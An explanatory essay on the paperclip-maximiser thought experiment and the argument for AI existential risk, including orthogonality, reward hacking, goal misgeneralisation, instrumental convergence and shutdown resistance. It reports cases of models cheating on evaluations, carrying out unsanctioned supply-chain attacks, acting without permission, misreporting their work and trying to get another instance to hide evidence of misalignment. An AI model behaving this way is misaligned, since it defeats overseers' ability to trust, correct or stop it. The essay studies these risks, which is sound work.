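# The paperclip maximiser and AI control of physical machines: the existential-risk argument and its critics

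## The thought experiment and the argument it illustrates

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a highly capable artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have no reason to stop once people had enough paperclips. It would use more and more metal, energy and land to make them, and people would die because they were in the way or because they needed the same resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the thought experiment in a short 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a comparable and permanent loss) use it to explain how an AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted.

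The example, though it sounds silly, illustrates an argument with several steps, and a person can accept some and reject others. Some of the steps look different now that software drives cars and runs factory equipment, but at least one looks exactly as it did in 2003.

### Two versions of the story

The 2003 paper concerns what Bostrom calls a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, from scientific discovery to sound judgment and dealing with others. The chess computer Deep Blue fails the test because it was good at one thing only. Corporations fail it too, and so does the scientific community: they are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect, and there are plenty of things that one person does better. (Nobody can hold a conversation in real time with "the scientific community".)

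The paper first mentions paperclips in a list of ways an artificial mind might differ from a human one. Bostrom finds it plausible that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and no desire to revolt. He finds it just as possible that its sole goal would be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Some pages later, he suggests that this might happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The resulting superintelligence would turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

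Bostrom says little more about the scenario and does not follow the AI step by step from its computer to the steelworks. He relies instead on general expectations that a superintelligence would quickly develop technologies such as molecular manufacturing and self-reproducing space probes, and that even one on an isolated computer with only a text interface might persuade its handlers to let it out. He concludes that the overall risk is lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help with other dangers.

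In the 2014 version, which the charity evaluator GiveWell summarised closely in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), designers build an AI to manage production in a factory and give it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI goes on to convert the Earth, and then growing parts of the observable universe, into paperclips. Bostrom also described an AI given the task of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, which rebuilds the Solar System as computing hardware to do so. He called this pattern "infrastructure profusion" and observed that it can come from goals that would have been "perfectly innocuous" if the AI had pursued them only to a limited extent.

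Retellings often combine the two versions. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about Bostrom, opens with the factory and ends with the 2003 wording. But the versions differ in ways that matter here. In the 2003 version, the goal is arbitrary or the result of a serious design error. In the factory version, someone does want paperclips, but the instruction leaves out everything else the owner cares about. The factory AI also controls machinery from the first day, whereas the 2003 superintelligence might have to gain that control through persuasion or invention.

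### Where the paperclips came from

It is unclear who thought of the example first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentioned an AI that does nothing but make paperclips in a message to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July that year. But academics write conference papers months ahead, and Yudkowsky mentioned the paperclips only in passing, so either man could have thought of the example first, or both could have done so independently. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) credits Bostrom, as do most popular accounts.

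Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the story. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the forum that Yudkowsky founded, many readers took the story to be about people who give an AI the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said he meant an AI whose makers aim at one goal but whose internal processes settle on another that looks random to any human observer. On this account, the "paperclips" were tiny molecular shapes that happened to satisfy the AI's goal using few resources, hence the later name "squiggle". Bostrom's programmers, with their faulty goal system, fit the reading that Yudkowsky rejects. The word *misaligned* covers both cases because it describes an AI whose goals or behaviour depart from what its makers or users intend, whatever the cause.

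### Indifference

Yudkowsky's later definition makes the central idea precise. An expected paperclip maximiser, writes Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, takes whatever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips, where each paperclip counts in proportion to the number of seconds it lasts. If $N(t)$ is the number of paperclips in existence at time $t$, the agent picks the action

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\int N(t)\,dt\;\middle|\;a\right]$$

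with the integral running over the lifetime of the universe. A paperclip that lasts two years is worth twice as much as one that lasts a single year. People do not occur anywhere in the expression. An action that kills everyone gets neither a penalty nor a bonus for doing so, and its rank depends only on what it does to $N$. The agent need not be a perfect calculator either. It is enough, on Yudkowsky's account, that of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one from which it expects more paperclips.

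A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, here paperclips. An *instrumental goal* is something the agent pursues because it helps to reach a final goal, such as steel, electricity, knowledge of metallurgy, or its own continued operation. In a 2014 interview, Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom gave two instrumental reasons why a paperclip AI would be better off without humans. Humans might switch it off, and their bodies contain atoms it could make into paperclips. Neither reason involves ill feeling, a point Yudkowsky makes in his much-repeated line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, and "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

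The paperclip story is an illustration rather than a forecast. According to the LessWrong entry, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such an AI and because they carry little emotional charge, unlike a cure for cancer or victory in a war. "It doesn't have to be paper clips. It could be anything," Bostrom told Salon in *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014). GiveWell likewise thought it unlikely that the paperclip or Riemann scenario would occur as told, and treated both as illustrations of a general failure in which an advanced agent with a harmless-looking goal seeks vast physical resources, including ones that people need. More generally, a *paperclip-style scenario* is a catastrophe in which a capable AI pursues a goal that its makers did not intend, or stated badly, and harms people as a side effect rather than out of malice.

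### Three things it is not

Yudkowsky's organisation, then still called the Singularity Institute, located the danger of AI in competition for scarce resources. It classed the "robot rebellion" familiar from films as science fiction, because it requires AIs to develop a primate's resentment of low status. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects even to calling a paperclip maximiser a psychopath, because the word implies a departure from human norms, which never applied to it any more than they apply to a nuclear weapon. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and do not care about people at all, people tend to die "as a side effect". Showing that computers have no hatred or ambition therefore rebuts the film version but not the thought experiment.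 GiveWell, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, found that many critics of the time had argued this way.

Deliberate misuse of AI is a separate danger from loss of control. A government that uses AI for mass surveillance, or a group that uses it to attack a power grid, may do enormous harm with a system that works exactly as its operators wish. GiveWell treated the two dangers separately and thought misuse was potentially as important. Bostrom made a similar distinction in 2003 when he warned that a superintelligence's creators might build it to serve only themselves. In a paperclip-style scenario, even the people who built the AI and gave it its orders would be horrified at the result. The two dangers need different remedies, because restricting who can use an AI doesn't help if it is dangerous no matter who uses it.

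In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a passage that circulates as a course reading, Bostrom imagines AI gradually coming to operate trains, cars, industrial and household robots and military vehicles. This mostly goes well, with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic or a drone firing at civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to errors of judgment by the AIs in control. Engineers can withdraw a fleet of trucks that drive badly and correct the fault without the software working against them. The paperclip maximiser, by contrast, does its job extremely well, and an engineer who comes to correct it is a threat to paperclip production.

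This last boundary is less sharp than the other two. A car whose designers rewarded it too strongly for speed might also crash because of a badly stated objective. But the car can't make plans that account for people trying to correct it, and much of the debate about AI and physical machines depends on how far that ability extends.

### The argument in five premises

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, similarly limits the field of AI existential safety to risks at least comparable in moral weight to extinction. The second half of the definition covers cases in which people survive, such as Bostrom's "false utopia", a world that people today might think desirable but that has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. Because the definition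 concerns humanity's prospects, an outcome can be catastrophic even if the universe remains interesting. The computer scientist Venkat Arun has speculated that relentless paperclip production might produce exploration, evolution and perhaps even a kind of culture, but he still calls the outcome plainly catastrophic for humanity.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) defends what he calls the standard argument for expecting such a catastrophe from a carelessly handled AI breakthrough. He was answering two philosophers who thought that the argument used the word "intelligence" in two senses. Bostrom's own summary in *Superintelligence*, which GiveWell reproduces, makes three points. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could shape the future by itself. It need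 not share any of the values that people associate with wisdom, because more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this claim the orthogonality thesis. And it would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit and to remove threats to itself, because agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones. He calls this claim instrumental convergence.

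For a discussion of physical machines it helps to cut the argument more finely:

1. A capable AI may have a goal that its makers would not endorse.
2. Such a goal gives the AI reason to gather resources and to avoid interruption.
3. The AI has, or can get, the means to act on the physical world.
4. Those means can grow until people cannot stop or replace it.
5. The chance of all this is high enough to matter now.

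Premises 1 and 2 correspond to Bostrom's points about values and resources. Premises 3 and 4 split the strategic advantage, which he treats as one thing, because an AI that can open a valve or steer a lorry has some physical means but is still very far from being unstoppable. The first four premises describe how a catastrophe could happen, and premise 5 gives a reason to act on that possibility. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the stakes justified serious thought even for someone who saw only a small probability of superintelligence soon. GiveWell reached a similar view in 2015, judging the risk plausible, the uncertainty extreme and the potential loss very large.

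The list also helps identify which premise a critic rejects. Someone who believes that real intelligence brings decent values with it denies premise 1. An engineer who has seen a production line stop because a two-dollar part was missing is more likely to doubt premise 4. Either objection, if correct, is enough to defeat the argument, but the two require entirely different evidence.

AI control of cars, factories and robots is evidence about premises 3 and 4. If a machine already takes commands from software, an AI would not have to build it or persuade someone to operate it. The more of the economy runs this way, the less an AI would need the brilliant inventions that the 2003 version relied on. The LessWrong entry suggests that if society keeps automating, an AI only just capable enough to count as general might take over the rest by "some relatively narrow-domain trick", with no runaway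 growth in its intelligence beforehand.

None of this affects premise 1, because connecting an AI to a factory floor changes what its output can do but not its goal. A badly misaligned system may never control a physical device, and the software running ten thousand warehouse robots may have no aim beyond moving boxes. Anyone who argues from the spread of robots to a paperclip-style catastrophe still has to explain how the AI would come to have the wrong goal.

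## Why a capable AI might pursue the wrong goal

Premise 1 is the modest claim that a capable AI may have a goal its makers would not endorse. Its defenders usually begin with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which supports less than many on both sides of the debate think.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that a mind could exist with nearly any combination of intelligence and goals.

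His full wording, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", leaves room for exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The environment can also create exceptions. Häggström imagines a far more powerful AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, in which case it gets a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal because that will result in more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, concludes that such cases refute only a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly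 every pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in any environment. They don't refute a weak version, on which nearly every pairing is compatible in some environment.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which does not include moral wisdom. In the same way, driving skill is as useful to a getaway driver as to an ambulance driver. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an AI could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever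 faculty is needed to grasp them.

Bostrom also draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every truth about human welfare and still have no motivation to promote it. The thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong, as long as a strong enough standing desire could override whatever motivation a belief brings with it.

His remaining reason is that possible minds vary far more than human minds do. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, however different they seem as people, and evolution gave both of them the usual human concerns with food, injury and reputation. An artificial mind need not have any of these concerns. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay than one with humanlike values.

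All this shows at most that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to logical possibility and says it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal, arbitrary or friendly, would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for moving from this claim of possibility to the claim that unfriendly AI is fairly likely, and then to the claim that intelligence tells us almost nothing about an agent's goals, so that a friendly AI would be a fluke. In the post's small and admittedly ambiguous poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have at most an extremely weak relationship.

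Nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with, and the post suggests that this wish could outweigh a good deal of technical difficulty. The "fluke" claim is therefore wrong to treat building an AI as a random draw from an enormous space of goals, very few of which leave room for people. The orthogonality thesis is also not enough to support the claim in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) that superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. That claim needs an explanation of how developers who want the right goal end up with the wrong one.

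### The plant manager and the sensor

There are two main explanations for why a capable AI might pursue the wrong goal, and a single factory can illustrate both. Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a plant that makes door hinges. The AI sets machine speeds, orders steel and schedules repairs. At the end of the line, a sensor counts each hinge as it breaks a beam of light. The engineers train the AI with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and the reward is the sensor's count.

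The owner wants hinges that customers will buy, made at a profit and without injuries. The reward covers none of that except through the beam. If $C$ is the count, then

$$C = G + F$$

where $G$ is the number of good hinges and $F$ is the number of counts that come from anything else: cracked hinges, hinges that go round twice, a flap of cardboard waving in front of the sensor. As long as $F$ stays near zero, $C$ is a fine measure of what the owner wants. But the AI earns as much from a unit of $F$ as from a unit of $G$, so training favours whichever is cheaper to produce. A feeble system may be unable to do anything except make hinges, whereas a more capable one is more likely to discover the cardboard. Here extra skill makes the result worse.

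The first route to a wrong goal is a badly stated objective. Researchers call the resulting behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes it as a system finding unexpected ways to technically satisfy its instructions while violating their intent.

The engineers could improve the measure by weighing and photographing each hinge and deducting points for accidents. This would help, but it is unclear how far this approach can go. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that designers can write a reward function by hand or have the system learn one. He thinks human values are too complex to write out, and that researchers are not close to inferring all of them from people's behaviour. The measure for a hinge factory would need to capture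 far less than all human values, as long as the AI's plans affect only the factory.

An AI can also learn the wrong goal even with a perfect sensor. Suppose every count during training matched a good hinge that somebody had ordered. An AI would have done well whether it wanted to fill orders with good hinges, to have the sensor's beam broken as often as possible, or to keep the line from ever stopping. Training rewards behaviour, and all three goals would have produced the same behaviour, so the reward gives no reason to expect the first goal rather than the others. If a customer then cancels an order, an AI that learned to keep the line moving continues to buy steel and make hinges that have no buyer, and it may treat the cancellation as an obstacle. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

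The first route resembles Bostrom's factory version of the paperclip story, and the second is closer to what Yudkowsky says he meant. Better measurement fixes a bad reward, but a mislearned goal requires either more varied training that includes cancelled orders and moved sensors, or a way to inspect what the system has learned. An outsider who sees the cardboard flap waving may not be able to tell what the AI's ultimate goal is, and the same difficulty affects all the evidence from real systems.

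Neither route necessarily leads to disaster. In a hinge factory, the most likely result of a mislearned goal is a surplus of hinges. Whether the harm goes further depends on premise 2, about resources and interruption.

### "It would know what we meant"

Many people object that an AI clever enough to outwit humanity would surely understand that the owner didn't want cardboard. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have both made versions of this objection. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the apparent paradox of superintelligent machines "feared to be too dumb to possess common sense".

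The usual reply is that an AI can understand what its owner wants without having that as its goal. The plant AI might be able to describe the owner's wishes perfectly, but if its goal is the count, it would use that knowledge in pursuit of that goal, for example to predict when the owner will come to inspect the line. People can also use their understanding of a rule's purpose to get around it. A tax adviser who understands exactly what the legislature intended is well placed to find the loophole.

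The objection still has some force. If an AI's goal is to do what people mean, then the better it understands them, the better it will fill the gaps in a careless instruction, and a badly stated objective becomes much less of a worry. But its makers have to give it that goal first, because an AI doesn't acquire the goal just by understanding people.

Tests of a recent model give the reply some support. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will use, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took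 it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have affected its behaviour. If the model did realise it was in a simulation, it was reasonable to call the action harmless. Even so, the model recognised a limit and crossed it, which the objection gives us no reason to expect.

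### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control requires general intelligence, but its claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal requires intelligence to be merely instrumental. People have general intelligence and reflect on their goals, so someone brought up to maximise paperclips could come to think it a silly way to live.

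Müller and Cannon question whether a purely instrumental intelligence could be dangerous. They point out that a chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its power supply and the people who control it. They ask why a system that could do this would not also consider whether winning matters. They imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. Defenders of the standard argument expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

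Häggström replies that the AI can think both thoughts, but it has to judge them by some standard. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal needs a criterion for "better", and the one it has is how many paperclips get made. By that criterion, changing goals is nearly always a mistake. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't overcome its fixation on paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never have been simply to make paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up".

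That answer is a little too easy. It makes the stability of final goals true by definition and leaves open whether any real AI will have such a tidy final goal. Häggström himself says it is debatable whether humans have final goals. He also leaves open whether moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's goals are, is correct. If there are such truths, and if grasping them moves any sufficiently intelligent mind, the paperclip maximiser might change its goal. But he answers the charge of ambiguity. An AI may need general intelligence to examine its goal, but examining the goal doesn't give it a new standard for judging it. Müller and Cannon accept that they could be wrong, and that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage whether or not anyone calls it superintelligent.

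*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against separating intelligence from values. It calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This may well be right about organisms, but a parasitic wasp's abilities are also tied to its values, and those values are bad for the caterpillars it parasitises. The biology suggests that an AI will have values that reflect how it came about, but whether we would like those values depends on its training.

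### Nobody builds paperclip maximisers

A more practical objection is that real AI systems are very different from the one in the thought experiment. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing, then train it further to follow instructions. No company gives a planner a formula for the number of paperclips in the universe and tells it to maximise that number. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) asks why a system that learned to predict text, rather than to optimise some physical quantity, would threaten anyone, but argues that the danger remains. Developers might also settle for AI services with bounded tasks, which *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists among several reasons for optimism.

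This objection weakens the argument more than the philosophical ones do, because it makes the 2003 version of the story, with its completely arbitrary goal, hard to believe of a language model. A system trained on so much human writing has human concepts to work with, and an instruction like "run the hinge factory" carries a lot of unstated context.

It does less to close the two routes. After the text-prediction stage, developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scores, such as programming problems in which the code has to pass a set of tests. Each score acts as a sensor and can go wrong in the same way. The danger also doesn't require a single goal. An AI plant manager that cares about output, cost, quality and punctuality would still be dangerous if it didn't care whether workers got hurt.

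### What recent systems have done

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR scored cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
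| Discard them | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and the middle one has a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task, the model put exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

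These cases closely resemble the cardboard flap example. In each, a capable system pursued a high score when the people who set the task wanted the work done. The transcripts don't establish what the model was ultimately pursuing, because a lasting goal of high scores and a narrow habit picked up in training could both produce them. METR adds that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, and it was testing capability more than alignment.

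OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR still found some reassurance in all this, because such overt misbehaviour is easy to catch, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to evade detection. A sceptic may fairly object that this reasoning treats both more and less misbehaviour as grounds for worry. METR holds that distinguishing a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehaviour takes deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

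The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, following the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the same model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete.

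The model may have overstepped its limits because training rewarded it heavily for finishing tasks and hardly at all for asking permission. This is only a guess, since OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause, and the public evidence consists of press reports about unpublished tests. Nothing in those reports suggests that the model had a project of its own. It overstepped while doing jobs that people had given it, which fits a model that put finishing the task ahead of staying within its limits much better than one with an alien goal. OpenAI also noticed the problem and held the model back, as sceptics would expect competent engineers to do.

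The best recent evidence for the optimists comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). They set AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. The ten included deception, power seeking and the hinge factory's problem, reward hacking, which they define as exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user actually wants. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score on three to five benchmarks and tried again.

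The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic. Because an agent could raise its score without improving the model's behaviour, Chen and colleagues also used a benchmark that the agents never saw. Models treated with the leading method for each failure still scored higher than the untreated model on that benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap on a behavioural audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

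This counts against the idea that bad behaviour in capable models can't be fixed. Once researchers can measure a failure, they may be able to train much of it away quickly and with few resources. But the study measured behaviour, and a model can behave well on every benchmark for more than one reason, just as the plant AI could before the customer cancelled. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which a mislearned goal might return. A monitor also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating, most of them resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance.

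The study also covers only failures that somebody has already built a test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzier tasks whose results are hard for people to check. Automated researchers could then make a convincing case that a new model is safe, but with an error that both they and their human supervisors miss. The developers would go ahead, believing they had succeeded.

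## Why many different goals would lead to seeking resources and avoiding shutdown

According to premise 2, almost any goal gives a capable AI reason to gather resources and avoid interruption, so an AI with the wrong goal would probably do more harm than filling a warehouse with unwanted hinges.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) introduced the idea with a robot that plays chess. He argued that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist attempts to turn it off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even if nobody programmed it to do these things. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so the goal of playing good chess gives it a reason to stay on. Omohundro recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning,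 while members of his lecture audiences stood up red in the face to dispute it.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that an advanced AI will have them unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People fill out their tax returns because not doing so would get in the way of most other things they want, and nobody would call that a drive.

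### Five goals that serve most others

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals, because achieving these would raise an agent's chance of success with a wide range of final goals. He gives five examples of such intermediate goals.

One common subgoal is self-preservation. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal by continuing to exist. The agent doesn't have to value its own existence, and "existence" may not mean much for software. If a program can copy itself, stopping one copy does little to hinder its goal as long as another copy keeps pursuing it.

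Bostrom considers the preservation of goals more fundamental than survival. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future self still has that goal. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a chess-playing robot would resist having checkers added to its goal because it would then play less chess. An agent might still change its goals to win the trust of partners who can inspect them, and one that had become very poor might accept payment to take on the goal of promoting a marketer's products.

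Two more are cognitive enhancement and better technology. An agent that reasons better makes better decisions, and one with better tools gets more of what it wants from the same materials. Both have costs, however, and an agent that can rely on good advice may not need to be clever. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. (He sees a similar phenomenon in academics who get tenure.)

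The last is acquiring resources. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into nearly anything: computers to plan with, backup systems, defences. Even an agent that cared about only one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to plan better and guard that region. But Bostrom restricts this claim more than people who cite it usually do. Acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to get them, can't turn them into something useful, or has rivals as powerful as itself. His case for *unlimited* acquisition concerns a superintelligence with no serious opposition, so he is already assuming much of premise 4.

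### Does someone have to build in a will to live?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador as suspecting that worries about AI seeking power come from treating AI as if it were human. On this view, animals fight to stay alive because evolution favoured those that did, but a machine did not evolve and will have no survival instinct unless an engineer builds one in.

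LeCun is probably right about instincts, and Bostrom agrees that an AI may place no value on its own survival. But the chess robot doesn't need an instinct to stay on. It stays on because that helps it win, just as a courier who may not care about vans keeps one in good repair to make deliveries. LeCun's view gives us a reason not to expect an AI to try to stay on when that would do nothing for its goal. If the robot's only goal were to win one tournament, it would have no reason to resist being switched off once the tournament was over.

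Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a stronger version of Müller and Cannon's point about chess programs. It argues that the program's goal has no meaning outside the search for moves, so extra computing power would never lead the program to consider that it could be unplugged. This is correct about chess programs and most of the software that runs machines. Omohundro's robot has to be a *general planner*, an AI that can form and carry out plans across many domains, and its model of the world has to include its own off switch. Nothing like that existed in 2008. Language models that write code and operate computers come much closer, since they can read about their own shutdown in an email.

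### Thirty-two paperclips

Giving an AI a modest goal might not stop it from seeking resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it checks that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. It can't be completely certain, so it keeps checking and gathers more resources to make further tests possible.

Suppose that success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0, and that after $k$ checks it believes it has succeeded with probability $p_k$. Another check is worth running if

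$$p_{k+1}-p_k > c$$

where $c$ is whatever the agent gives up by running it. The first recount might reveal a bent paperclip. The thousandth adds almost nothing, but almost nothing is still more than zero. So the agent never stops if $c$ is zero, which means that checking has no relevant cost and that no other action has a higher expected value.

That condition is demanding. A probability can't exceed 1, so all the checks together can't add more than 1 to the agent's expected score. If each check also lowers the score by at least one millionth, fewer than a million can be worth running, and then the agent stops. A designer could deduct points for electricity use, or tell the agent to stop once it is 99 per cent sure it has met its target. Bostrom's case shows that a small target doesn't guarantee a small effort, but it doesn't show that effort is hard to limit.

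But the charge can be incomplete, as the hinge factory's sensor was. An agent charged for electricity but not for the neighbours' water can still take the water without charge. How easy physical resources must be to obtain before seizing them is worthwhile is a separate question, about machines rather than goals.

### Would it keep the goal it has?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality gives an agent no reason to preserve its goals. On their account, an agent is instrumentally irrational when it fails to take the means to a goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. She never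 neglects a goal while she has it, so by their definition she is not instrumentally irrational.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knowingly chooses something that will prevent it. Another participant distinguishes two kinds of agent, which maximise different sums:

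$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\right]\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ is the agent's present values, and $V_t$ is its values at time $t$. The left-hand kind of agent judges the whole future by its present values, so it protects them. The right-hand kind would, if it could, immediately give itself values that are very easy to satisfy.

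Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser is of the left-hand kind by definition, because it counts paperclips over the lifetime of the universe. The reply therefore succeeds for that agent, but the definition doesn't show whether training will produce agents like it. Southan accepts that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons, and says the paper disputes only the claim that instrumental rationality alone would make it do so.

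### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues wanted to replace intuitions about chess robots with mathematics. A small decision tree shows how their reasoning works:

```
          +-- shut down ------- outcome 1 (off for good)
          |
start ----+
          |                 +-- outcome 2
          +-- stay on ------+-- outcome 3
                            +-- outcome 4
```

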